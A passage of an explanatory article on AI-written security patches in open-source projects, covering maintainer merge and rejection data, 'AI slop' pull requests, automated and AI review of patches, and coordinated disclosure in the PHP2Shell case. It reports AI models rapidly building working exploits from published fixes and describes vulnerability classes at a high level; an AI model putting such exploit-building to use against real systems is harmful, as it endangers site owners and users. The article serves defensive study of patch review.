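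Rabbi and colleagues also found that maintainers of projects with more open PRs were less likely to merge an agent's security PR, but took no longer to decide. If tired reviewers were approving patches without checking them carefully, the merge rate should have risen with the number of open PRs. This is only a correlation, and maintainers who reject more patches are not necessarily rejecting the right ones.

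### Why maintainers say no

Two of the authors read the discussion of all 219 rejected security PRs in the sample and sorted them by reason:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| Closed after a period of inactivity | 12.3% |
| Introduced a bug or broke compatibility | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| Added nothing useful | 5.5% |
| Somebody else had already made the change | 5.0% |
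| Comments too ambiguous to classify | 5.0% |
| Failed tests or had too few | 4.1% |
| Code style or formatting | 3.7% |
| Opened only to run the automated tests | 3.2% |
| Did not fit the project's direction | 2.3% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 1.8% |
| Out of date, or conflicted with other changes | 1.9% |

Maintainers cite a fault in the patch's code, design, tests or style in only about a quarter of rejections. They rarely say explicitly that they distrust AI, though distrust could be behind some of the unexplained rejections. Closing a PR for inactivity is often automatic. In one case, a bot closed the PR seven days after marking it as stale, so perhaps nobody had judged the patch.

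Explaining a change more fully did not seem to help get it merged. The researchers used a trained classifier to check whether 2,823 commit messages, the short notes attached to individual code changes, described both the change and the reason for it. About 70% did, and 45.6% of those belonged to merged PRs, compared with 58.0% of the rest.

The reversal is partly another effect of the mix of agents, because Codex wrote mostly poor messages but had most of its PRs merged. Better messages went with more merges for Codex and fewer for Devin, and message quality made almost no difference for the other three. This slightly eases the worry that a fluent explanation will get a wrong patch accepted. But a commit message is much shorter than the explanation in a PR's description, and the study did not test whether explanations made reviewers less critical.

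### PRs that maintainers call "slop"

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality contributions generated with little effort. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. Removing false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 people. Unlike AIDev, the sample runs to July 2026. It covers every kind of change, not just security.

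Maintainers had merged 11 of the 1,786 labeled PRs, or 0.6%. They closed half of the unmerged ones within about six and a half hours. The merge rate doesn't show how AI-written patches fare in general, because maintainers mostly apply the label to PRs they have decided to refuse. The increase in new labeled PRs, from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, is more informative.

Contributors disclosed that they had used AI in 13.9% of these PRs, and in another 1.6% only after a maintainer asked. The label records a maintainer's opinion, so some of the other contributors may not have used AI. Only 4.1% of contributors objected to the label or the rejection.

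The most common reason that maintainers gave was none at all, in 439 cases. Next came:

- breaking the project's policy on AI (141)
- changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122)
- simply looking AI-generated (117)
- pointless changes (92)
- breaking other contribution rules (88, plus 79 that bots caught)
- the author's profile, such as a new account opening many PRs at once (82)

Maintainers said in only 64 cases that the patch did not fix the underlying problem. They might have found more if they had read further, but a maintainer who has decided that a pull request is slop has no reason to check whether it is correct.

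Maintainers could not have identified these PRs as AI-written by their size. The median one changed two files and 37 lines, and the median PR in a large study from before AI coding tools also changed two files. Two-thirds of the AI-written PRs referred to an existing issue in the project.

The burden appears to be very uneven. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any PRs with the label. Two of them, Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python library for building command-line tools), supplied 42% of those PRs and 339 of the 439 cases without a reason. Other projects may receive just as much slop and call it something else, so Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

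People new to a project seem to be having a harder time getting PRs of any kind merged. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) used activity from 2023 and 2024 at 294 large projects to predict 2025 activity if earlier trends had continued. The projects received 6.8% more PRs than predicted, and the share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the merged share was 18% lower than predicted. The study did not identify which PRs were written with AI and had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could be partly responsible. If the pattern is real, it affects anyone who uses an agent to write a good security patch for a project they have never worked on.

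### Merged patches can be wrong

None of these studies checked whether the merged security fixes were correct. Siddiq and colleagues leave that for future work. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan to scan the code before and after PRs that mention vulnerabilities, but has no results yet.

Rabbi and colleagues did something similar to look for new flaws. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the 675 security PRs (15.4%), the new version had at least one alert that the old one did not. There were 853 alerts in total, and the most common types were:

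- **Inefficient text patterns (36%).** An attacker can send text that takes the program an extremely long time to match against the pattern.
- **Command injection (13%).** The program builds an operating-system command from text that an attacker may control.
- **Path traversal (10%).** An attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the folder the program is supposed to use.

The first two types rank high because of a few PRs. No more than 15 Copilot PRs that maintainers rejected produced 289 of the 306 alerts for inefficient patterns and 92 of the 110 for command injection. Path traversal is more worrying because maintainers merged the PRs containing at least 57 of its 87 alerts.

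If we add up the figures for each agent, Semgrep found a new problem in 51 of the 354 merged PRs (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%), so the alerts had little to do with the decision. Not every alert is a real vulnerability, and Semgrep can't detect whether a patch fixed the flaw it was meant to fix. But if reviewers had reliably stopped patches with such problems, alerts should have been noticeably less common in the merged PRs.

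Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 "silent" PRs to Python projects, which maintainers had merged or closed without comment or discussion. These made up about 70% of the agents' PRs to those projects. Semgrep detected the same number of vulnerabilities before and after 98.5% of the silent PRs, and the results for merged and rejected PRs were very similar. This is limited evidence because most of these PRs had nothing to do with security, so one would expect no change. Nearly all of them (4,557) also came from Codex, and maintainers had merged 95.7% of those.

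Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for PRs that repaired a mistake in an earlier merged PR. People labelled a sample of the possible repairs, and a language model whose labels agreed well with theirs labelled the rest. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent PRs had needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the repairs to agent PRs came from the same agent that wrote the original.

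Kraishan instead looked at reversals over 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for human PRs, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents did not differ clearly from humans. Codex had the lowest rate of reversals, although Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that its PRs needed repairs more often than any other agent's. Reversals are a different measure from repairs. Kraishan counted commits that looked like reversals and touched the file the PR had changed most, so the count could include reversals of somebody else's work.

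Both methods count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A repair rate of about 4% is far below the 20% of plausible patches that Team Atlanta found to be wrong even from the best agents. Everyday changes are probably easier than the contest's vulnerabilities, but an incomplete security fix can go unnoticed for much longer than a month because the program works normally until someone attacks it.

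### Rejected patches can be right

A rejection is also poor evidence that a patch is wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected PRs showed a clear failure by the agent. For 12 of the PRs labelled as slop, maintainers used at least part of the change in another PR. Another 76 duplicated a PR that was already open, so their code may have been fine.

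For these reasons, the 54% merge rate for vulnerability fixes can't be used as a success rate. It is also out of date, because the agents in AIDev are from 2025 and newer ones make fewer mistakes that tests miss. The rise in PRs labelled as slop suggests that maintainers have changed too.

The dataset also misses some of the most important patches. Maintainers often handle serious vulnerabilities through private channels. A developer may also leave any mention of security out of a public PR to avoid alerting attackers, and a keyword search would not find that PR.

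The 70% merge rate in Patch the Planet is more recent, but it leaves out rejections and covers patches from engineers who had got to know each project. Few people who send AI-written fixes to strangers' projects get to know the project first.

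## How much of the checking can machines do?

Automated checks can reject most patches that stop a crash but are still wrong. In a test by Meta, an automated comparison rejected 32 of 39 wrong patches and kept all five good ones. But each check tests a patch against an existing reference, such as an input, a test or the old program, so it can't be used to determine how the software should behave in a case that nobody has specified.

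Meta published that result in 2025 with AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI-written fixes to flaws found by fuzzing. The announcement includes a textbook buffer overflow small enough to follow through every check. A C function copies a user's text into an eight-byte buffer without checking the text's length. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the buffer has room for seven characters, and longer text spills into the memory that follows. Meta's patch copies at most seven characters and then adds the zero byte, so the user loses anything after the seventh character.

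Suppose a worse patch rejects any text longer than 50 characters but changes nothing else in the function, and the proof of concept is a string of 100 As.

### Compiling, replaying and testing

Compiling the patched program shows only that the code is valid and its parts fit together. Both patches compile, but a patch that changed nothing would compile too.

The next step is to replay the proof of concept. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), another benchmark for AI-written patches, requires the input to trigger the flaw before the patch and not after it. Trail of Bits adds a third run in patching-bugs, a plugin for coding agents that it introduced in *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?* (2026). The agent removes the patch and checks that the bug returns. If the bug does not return, something else, such as a change in the test environment, may have stopped the crash.

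A successful replay shows that one input no longer crashes the program. Both patches pass, although a string of 20 As would still overflow the buffer with the 50-character patch. If a flaw causes a crash only some of the time, a faulty patch could pass by luck, and Meta left such flaws out of its benchmark. Even so, a replay takes almost no effort and saves the reviewer work. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who found its proofs of concept "excellent for verification".

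The project's existing tests show only that the behaviour they cover has not changed, so they can miss even a patch that makes a function refuse all input. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a wrong patch for OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools. The program read a number from a name and used it as a position in a list without checking that the list was long enough, which could make it crash. The patch added a check but reversed another condition, so the program rejected every name it could read, including all the valid ones. The patch compiled and stopped the crash, and it passed the developers' tests because none of them covered this behaviour.

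Mutation testing can reveal such a gap beforehand. As Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* (2025) explains, a tool makes small deliberate mistakes in the code, such as reversing a condition or removing a line, and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If the tests still pass after the tool reverses a condition in the patched function, they would not have caught the OpenSC mistake either. The main drawback is time, because the tool must recompile and retest the program for every mistake. Testing only the functions that a patch changes would be much faster.

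Passing tests also doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept the patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from a benchmark that normally grades them by running tests, and they would have rejected many that passed. Human judgement is also a noisy standard, since the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore reports the AI results relative to that figure.

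A new regression test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) had a single agent write both the fix and the test. That agent produced tests for at least as many bugs as an agent that wrote only tests, and at least as many plausible fixes as one that wrote only fixes.

That saves effort, but it makes the test weaker evidence that the fix is right. If an agent wrongly sets the limit at 50 characters, it will test 51 characters, and the test will pass. A better test would try seven and eight characters, the lengths on either side of the real limit.

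### Fuzzing the patched program

To fuzz a patch, a developer needs a harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test. The developer usually also compiles the program with sanitizers, which stop it at the first illegal memory access, even one that wouldn't have crashed it. A fuzzer would soon try 20 characters and break the 50-character patch. It would also catch a patch that copied eight characters and then added the zero byte, even though writing one byte too far might never cause a visible crash.

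Meta's patch passes no matter how long the fuzzer runs, but so does a patch that makes the function return immediately, because a function that does nothing cannot cause an overflow. Fuzzing shows that the program did not crash on the inputs the fuzzer tried, in the code those inputs reached. It does not show whether the output was right.

In AutoPatchBench's trial run, several models tried to fix 113 of the simpler flaws, those whose cause lay within one function. They wrote patches that compiled and stopped the crash for about 60% of the flaws, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws had patches that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro's patches stopped the crash for 69 flaws (61.1%) and passed every check for six (5.3%).

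Those models are long out of date, and Meta tested them with a deliberately basic patch generator. The gap has narrowed, but it is still large. In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found that the best three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of the tasks but passed only 75% to 82% when the test included the extra attack inputs from fuzzing. Adding checks of the program's normal behaviour caused an even larger drop, to roughly half of the tasks.

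Good fuzzing used to need a specialist, and this is changing quickly. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes work on a widely used compression library that would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The engineers gave the model a goal, which was to find a dangerous class of bug, but did not tell it how. The model decided that reading such heavily reviewed code was a poor use of its effort and built a fuzzing setup:

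- It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, the functions and tools through which data reaches the library.
- It compiled the library with two sanitizers, one for memory errors and one for operations that the C language leaves undefined.
- It made extra builds with unusual options switched on, to reach code that the standard build leaves out.
- It turned the library's existing tests of edge cases into starting inputs for the fuzzer.

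OSS-Fuzz already had a zlib harness that passes random inputs to the library's file functions. The model's most successful harness found bugs in legitimate states that arise only when the operating system cannot take data as fast as the library supplies it. A patch to that code could have passed the old harness indefinitely without the fuzzer ever reaching those states.

The setup also needed rules about which crashes count. Early on, the model crashed a decompression function, but only by calling it in a way that real software almost certainly never would, so it logged the crash as unreachable and moved on. Trail of Bits says that without strict rules, an agent will confidently report large numbers of false alarms.

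Trail of Bits built this setup to find flaws, not to check patches, and has not measured how many bad patches it would stop. But the same harness can test every later change to the code. Trail of Bits has also added new tests and fuzzing harnesses to the projects it helps, which may be more useful to a maintainer than any one fix.

### Comparing old and new behaviour

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It can catch patches that make the program do the wrong thing without crashing, provided there is a reliable version to compare the patched one with.

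AutoPatchBench compares each patch with the developers' own fix. A script uses a debugger to pause both programs after the patched code has run, then compares the values of variables, arguments and results. To see how well this works, security experts judged 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had already passed ten minutes of fuzzing:

| Experts' verdict | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison | Total |
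|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |

The comparison caught 82% of the wrong patches, but 7 of the 12 patches that passed it were still wrong because few of the original 44 were right. If only 20 patches in 100 were wrong at the start, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, the same catch rate would leave about four wrong patches among the 84 that passed.

The lack of false alarms is less certain because it rests on only five good patches. A checker that wrongly rejected a third of all good patches would still have a 13% chance of accepting all five. Meta also mentions blind spots in the method. The script treated the two programs as equivalent if both ran out of time, and in some cases the crashing input never reached the point where the script was supposed to compare the programs.

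A maintainer with a newly discovered flaw has no finished fix to compare a patch against. Sarker and Lahiri use the vulnerable program instead, because it is always available and usually handles harmless inputs correctly. A patch should change only how the program handles the attack input. In the OpenSC case, the vulnerable program accepts a valid name that the bad patch rejects, so running both on a single ordinary name exposes the mistake.

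One test used 134 patches written by developers and 251 that stopped a crash but changed other behaviour. Running the two versions of the program side by side caught 64% of the 251, up from 6%. A variant of this method that used a language model to suggest revealing inputs caught 79%, though a model that reasons about code without running it can report differences that do not exist.

This sort of check gives the reviewer an input that the old and new programs handle differently. Deciding whether the program should reject one particular name is much easier than deciding whether a patch is correct in general.

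The check also flags some good patches, since a developer may change behaviour on purpose. Another OpenSC flaw came from a reversed condition. The program freed a file record when an operation succeeded and then tried to use it. When the operation failed, the program carried on. With the developers' fix, it frees the record and stops only if the operation fails. The fix is clearly right, but it changes what happens after a failure that had not crashed the old program, so the check flags it.

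Meta's patched program produces the same output as the old one for text of up to seven characters. At eight, the old program may well print the whole text correctly while writing one byte where it shouldn't. Unless a sanitizer detects the bad write, comparing the two programs' outputs will flag the repair as a regression.

When the text is too long for the buffer, the old program overflows, so comparing the patched program with it can't settle whether the function should cut the text short or return an error. Cutting it short might be fine for a label on the screen. But if the text is a user name, two people whose names share the first seven letters could end up in the same account, so the function should return an error.

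### Searching for variants and proving the fix

The checks so far look at the code the patch changed. A variant search looks for the same mistake in the rest of the program. Somebody describes the mistake as a pattern, here an unchecked copy of outside text into a fixed buffer, and a tool or a language model searches for matches. Past vulnerabilities are a good source of patterns. Engineers on Patch the Planet used old CVEs to find related bugs, which PentesterLab (2026) describes as one of the most interesting parts of the work.

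If the search finds nothing, no other code in the program matches the description. But a search for the standard copying function would miss a loop that a programmer wrote to copy one character at a time. The search also depends on having understood the flaw. After the agent's patch for mruby in PatchBench, assigning to a slice of an array still led to the same illegal read. Someone who thought the only problem was a missing guard at the crash might not have checked slice assignment.

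The patching-bugs plugin tries to avoid this by having the agent work out which security rule the code broke and enforce that rule, not just block the reported input. For the buffer, the rule would be that no text longer than seven characters may reach the copy. Trail of Bits is still building a test of whether this produces better patches.

Formal proof is the strongest check. A developer states a property mathematically, and a program verifies that the code satisfies it for every possible input. For Meta's patch, the property could be that the function never writes outside its buffer. A fuzzer can try millions of text lengths, but a proof covers all of them. Both the 50-character patch and the patch that writes one byte too far would fail.

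A patch that refuses all text would also pass, because it never writes outside the buffer. The developer would have to add a second property, that text of up to seven characters gives the same result as before, and a third for longer text. To write the third, the developer would have to decide whether to cut the text or return an error, which the other checks left open. With a proof, the reviewer has to judge the specification instead of the patch. This helps only if the specification is shorter and easier to check, or if the project can reuse it for many patches.

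For a large program, the specification also has to include assumptions about everything around the patched function, and a false assumption can make the proof worthless. Meta notes that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits describes one in Lean, a leading proof checker, that would have let it accept a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. None of the patching benchmarks discussed here used formal proof, so there is no catch rate to compare with the others.

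### AI reviewers

A language model can also read a patch and review it as a colleague would. This needs no harness or specification, and the model can comment on things a test cannot check, such as whether the fix is in the right place. But a model that only reads the patch relies on the text of the code alone. *PATCHEVAL* gives this as a limitation of using models as judges, even when they can see the correct patch.

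The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, tested it on the last 1,000 kernel changes labeled as fixing an earlier mistake. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the original bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, so this impressive result suggests that an AI reviewer can find about half of what human reviewers miss. It doesn't support the developers' claim that Sashiko is in some sense already better than people, because the sample excludes bugs that reviewers caught before they reached the kernel.

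The false-alarm rate is in dispute. Sashiko's developers put it well under 20%, based on limited manual checks, and consider most of the false alarms debatable. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, summarises an argument among kernel maintainers. Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing changes to memory management, and pointed out that about 60% of its reviews found real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that a review can contain several comments, so the share of comments that are right must be lower. For example, if every review had four comments and each successful review found one real bug, only 15% of the comments a maintainer had to read would be right.

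Besides wasting time, a false alarm could add a bug. A reader's comment under LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026) suggests that a convincing but mistaken remark could lead a developer to "correct" code that was right. This is speculation but plausible, and a detection rate would not measure this harm.

People also disagree about what an AI review means. In the kernel mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, a developer objected to a bot marking patches as reviewed, because the kernel's rules define that mark as a reviewer's statement of opinion. Another participant replied that no rule forbids it. Other maintainers may rely on the mark when deciding how closely to read a patch.

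Google runs its bug-finding agents over all proposed changes to Chrome every 24 hours. Close to the time of submission, other models scan changes for dangling pointers, unsafe arithmetic and small edits that make previously safe code elsewhere dangerous. This scanning stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026, including one critical one.

Google does not say how many vulnerabilities the scans missed, so the 20 they found could be most of them or a small part. It also does not say how many false alarms developers had to deal with. AppSec Santa (2026) similarly points out that Google published how many Chrome bugs it fixed, but not how many fixes it reversed, how many caused regressions, or how often the critic agent rejected a patch.

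### Making the reviewer prove it

Trail of Bits has tried to reduce false alarms by making the AI reviewer demonstrate each claim. It started with its own patches, after learning that some of its Patch the Planet fixes had broken things. An agent reviewed the more than 130 patches that the company's engineers had written and maintainers had merged. It tried to demonstrate each suspected regression by running the program before and after the change, and engineers then judged the results.

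In one run, the agent flagged 58 candidate regressions, and the engineers confirmed 21 (36%). Of these, 16 changed how the software worked, four broke a build or a test, and one made the software slower. None weakened a security protection. If each came from a different patch, 16% of the patches had a confirmed regression, even though an engineer and a maintainer had accepted every patch. The real share could be higher, because repeated runs kept producing new candidates.

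The company turned this experience into regression-hunt, the second of its two plugins. It works in four steps:

1. An agent follows the changed code to the places where users or other programs can reach it, and lists what might have broken.
2. It tries to reproduce each problem on a running copy of the software.
3. A fresh agent, which has not seen the earlier conversation, repeats the demonstration.
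4. Another agent decides whether the evidence meets a strict definition of a regression. A bug that existed before the patch does not count, and neither does an incomplete fix.

The plugin produced 25% fewer false alarms (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%) than a Codex agent asked only to review the change for regressions. The plugin also filed some of the 21 known regressions as borderline because it could not gather enough evidence to confirm them. Trail of Bits had used the same merged patches when designing the plugin, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar code.

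Any reviewer, human or machine, faces this trade-off. A strict standard of proof spares the maintainer false alarms but lets through the regressions that are hardest to prove.

### Choosing among several patches

Another approach is to have several agents fix the same flaw and ask a model which patch is best. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains why the team combined agents in the AI Cyber Challenge. The team had first tried to build a single agent for every kind of flaw, but that agent became complicated and unreliable, and improvements for one kind often didn't help with others.

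In its 2026 experiment, Team Atlanta used GPT-5.3 Codex, running in GitHub's Copilot, as a selector to choose among patches that had all passed the automated checks. The selector received between three and ten patches for each flaw, and the team told it only that some of them might be wrong. The team had already judged every patch by hand, so it could score the selector's choices immediately.

For flaws with at least one wrong patch, the selector's choices beat every individual agent at almost every group size, and tied with the best one when it had seven or eight candidates. Across all the flaws, it did at least as well as the best agent in the group. That is useful because a project doesn't know in advance which agent will be best. Three candidates gave the best results on average. Larger groups cost more without reliably helping, although one trial with eight did better by a single patch.

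Team Atlanta thinks comparing patches helps. Someone who sees only the 50-character patch might wonder briefly about the number and move on, but the number looks arbitrary next to a patch that uses the buffer's size.

The selector had to choose one of the patches it received, so if all three were wrong, it would pick a wrong one. A project that wants protection against bad patches also needs a checker that can reject every candidate.

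### Why a second checker should be independent

Suppose an agent writes 100 plausible patches and 20 are wrong. The table shows how many wrong patches remain after different kinds of second check, using catch rates invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Second check | Wrong patches left | Good patches left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Rejects 50% of the wrong patches and 5% of the good ones | 10 | 76 | 12% |
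| Shares the author's blind spots: rejects 10% of the wrong patches and 5% of the good ones | 18 | 76 | 19% |
| Two independent checkers, each rejecting 50% of the wrong patches and 5% of the good ones | 5 | 72 | 6% |

The independent checker leaves 86 patches, 10 of them wrong, and the checker that shares the author's blind spots leaves 94, 18 of them wrong. The two have the same false-alarm rate, and a maintainer who saw only their comments would think them equally careful.

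Adding another checker helps only if it catches wrong patches that the others miss. If the second checker in the last row caught exactly the same wrong patches as the first, but raised its false alarms independently, it would remove about four more good patches and no wrong ones, so the share of wrong patches among those left would rise slightly.

Suppose a human reviewer then accepts every good patch and catches 54% of the wrong ones, the average for reviewers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security flaws. About nine wrong patches would get into the software with no machine check, about five after the independent checker, and about eight after the checker with shared blind spots. The reviewer would probably catch less than 54% after a machine check, because the wrong patches that pass it are likely to be the ones that look right.

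The reviewer also doesn't save much reading, since even the independent checker only reduces the pile from 100 patches to 86. Machine checks of this kind mainly make each hour of review safer. They reduce the hours only if they also provide information the reviewer would otherwise have to find, such as an input on which the old and new programs differ.

A catch rate of 10% is plausible. In the FLAWED study, graders caught the Copy Fail off-by-one error in only 24 of 248 patches because their reference answer contained it too. Even when the checkers are different models, they can miss the same error if they rely on the same faulty information.

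Different AI agents also tend to fail on the same problems. All 11 agents failed on 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks. If each had failed 70% of the tasks at random, which is far worse than the leading agents did, all 11 would have failed on only about four of the same tasks. The agents were writing patches, and judging them may be easier. But a second model may be least able to help with the patches that the first one got wrong.

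A model can sometimes help check its own work. Team Atlanta's selector improved the results even though it ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, which had also written some of the candidates. Using a new agent can also help, because an agent that hasn't seen the author's reasoning has to examine the evidence itself. For this reason, regression-hunt gives the demonstration to a new agent, and each step in Trail of Bits' plugins passes on raw evidence as well as a conclusion.

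Running the program is a more independent check than asking another model to read it. An overflow occurs whether or not the patch's author expected it, though somebody still has to choose inputs that trigger it. Checking intended behaviour requires information that the author did not have. A second model that sees only Meta's function and the crash report has no basis for flagging a patch that cuts the text at seven characters. It might flag the patch if it also had documentation showing that the text is a user name.

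## When should a fix ship with less review?

A project should shorten review only when attackers are already exploiting a flaw or are likely to start before a reviewer could finish. Few flaws are that urgent, but AI has made waiting to fix them more dangerous because it helps attackers find a flaw from very little information.

### Why a visible fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The changed lines show the file and function, a new check often shows which condition was missing, and the test that comes with the patch may contain an input that triggers the flaw. In the deleted-image example, an attacker who sees a patch that keeps the image in memory until the drawing finishes could guess that the flaw involves deleting an image partway through a drawing. If the source code is secret, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the compiled program,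 though this takes more work.

The patch gap, the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users, gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Security engineers call this an "N-day" attack. Google says a fix in Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach the version most people use, unless engineers copy it to that version directly.

AI models can now do much of the attacker's work. Hacktron, a security firm, gave several models the source code of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and asked them to study its security fixes and build a working exploit. OpenAI's Sol Ultra completed every step.

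A case from July 2026 shows how short the delay can be. A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber had the same model look for a way to run code on a WordPress site without logging in. The model found one in just over ten hours, for about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The firm withheld the details for a weekend so that site owners could update. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that two other firms, Calif and Hacktron, independently rebuilt the full attack that weekend.

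Calif then built a second stage, which takes over the rest of the server. Ryan A. (2026) writes in *The WordPress Chain Massacre* that this would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks, and that Calif did it with Codex in under an hour.

All three firms employ experts who know what to ask for and can tell when a model has made a mistake, so an unskilled attacker would probably do worse. The firms also benefit from impressive demonstrations.

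InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. He argues that this weakens embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy in coordinated disclosure, so projects need to patch and release faster. Following up a vague hint used to take weeks, but an agent can pursue a hundred of them with little effort, even if most lead nowhere.

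### Attackers ignore most flaws

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to a VulnCheck figure that the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. That share has stayed about the same even though the number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in a year, to over 100,000. The number of exploited flaws therefore rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

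For a typical patch, the risk from a short delay is much lower than 1.4%, because that figure includes attacks at any time, not only those in the few days when a patch waits for a reviewer. But it leaves out unnoticed attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

The risk from a particular flaw can also be far from the average. A maintainer should assume a much higher risk if strangers can reach the program over the internet without logging in, a working exploit is public, or someone has already seen attempts to exploit the flaw.

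### PHP2Shell: a fix that took two years

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the first flaw. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid. The second flaw resembles a use-after-free that carries over from one web request to a later one.

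A PHP developer noticed the first flaw in 2024. Nobody had a practical way to attack it, so clearer problems took priority. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback. One broke compatibility with existing programs, another made it easier to knock a server offline, and a third required changes to thousands of third-party extensions.

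*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation that work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. The team worked by consensus and, in the Foundation's words, "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". The Foundation has since called the delay a structural failure. More reviewers for finished patches would not have helped much, because the hard part was choosing a design.

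On 11 August 2026, Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, reported the flaws and had a small working exploit. OpenAI, the cloud-security company Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The Foundation made the fixes its security team's top priority.

People led this work, and Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, credits three developers the Foundation pays full time, who spent "their days and nights" in PHP's C code. The same mistake could appear in many places, and missing one instance would have meant another emergency release.

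The release came 71 days after Calif's report, partly because the PHP project publishes source code and leaves others to build the version that people install. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others had to package the fix first. Close to 100 vendors eventually knew about the flaw while it was still secret. The PHP team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. It also prepared fixes for three versions of PHP that it no longer supports.

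### The last five days

The secret held for about two months and then fell apart in less than a week.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night. |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack. Chainguard receives the full details and helps test the fixes. |
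| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start circulating online. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working. It deletes the video, but copies spread. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds. |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's coordinated release. |

Chainguard's discovery strongly supports Madhavapeddy's argument. In August, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised projects to announce only that a security release is coming and when, never the component, the symptom or the affected versions. Chainguard had about as much information as such an announcement would give. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt were enough. He was defending a controversial decision and had reason to make the discovery sound easy, but the other companies'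 audits make his account plausible.

When the CVE numbers leaked, the PHP team moved the release from 22 October to 21 October. By then it was not waiting for reviewers, but distributors were still packaging the fix, and publishing immediately would have left many users without an easy way to install it.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives Lorenc's reasons for not waiting: the flaw was easy to find, much was already public, and other security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. Barnes sides with the Foundation.

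Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the patches came out, and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found no confirmed compromises in the reports available on the evening of 21 October. The two accounts may describe the same events, because the attempts could have failed. Some of the exploits shown in screenshots were also fake. Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP team, checked several and found that the attacks worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

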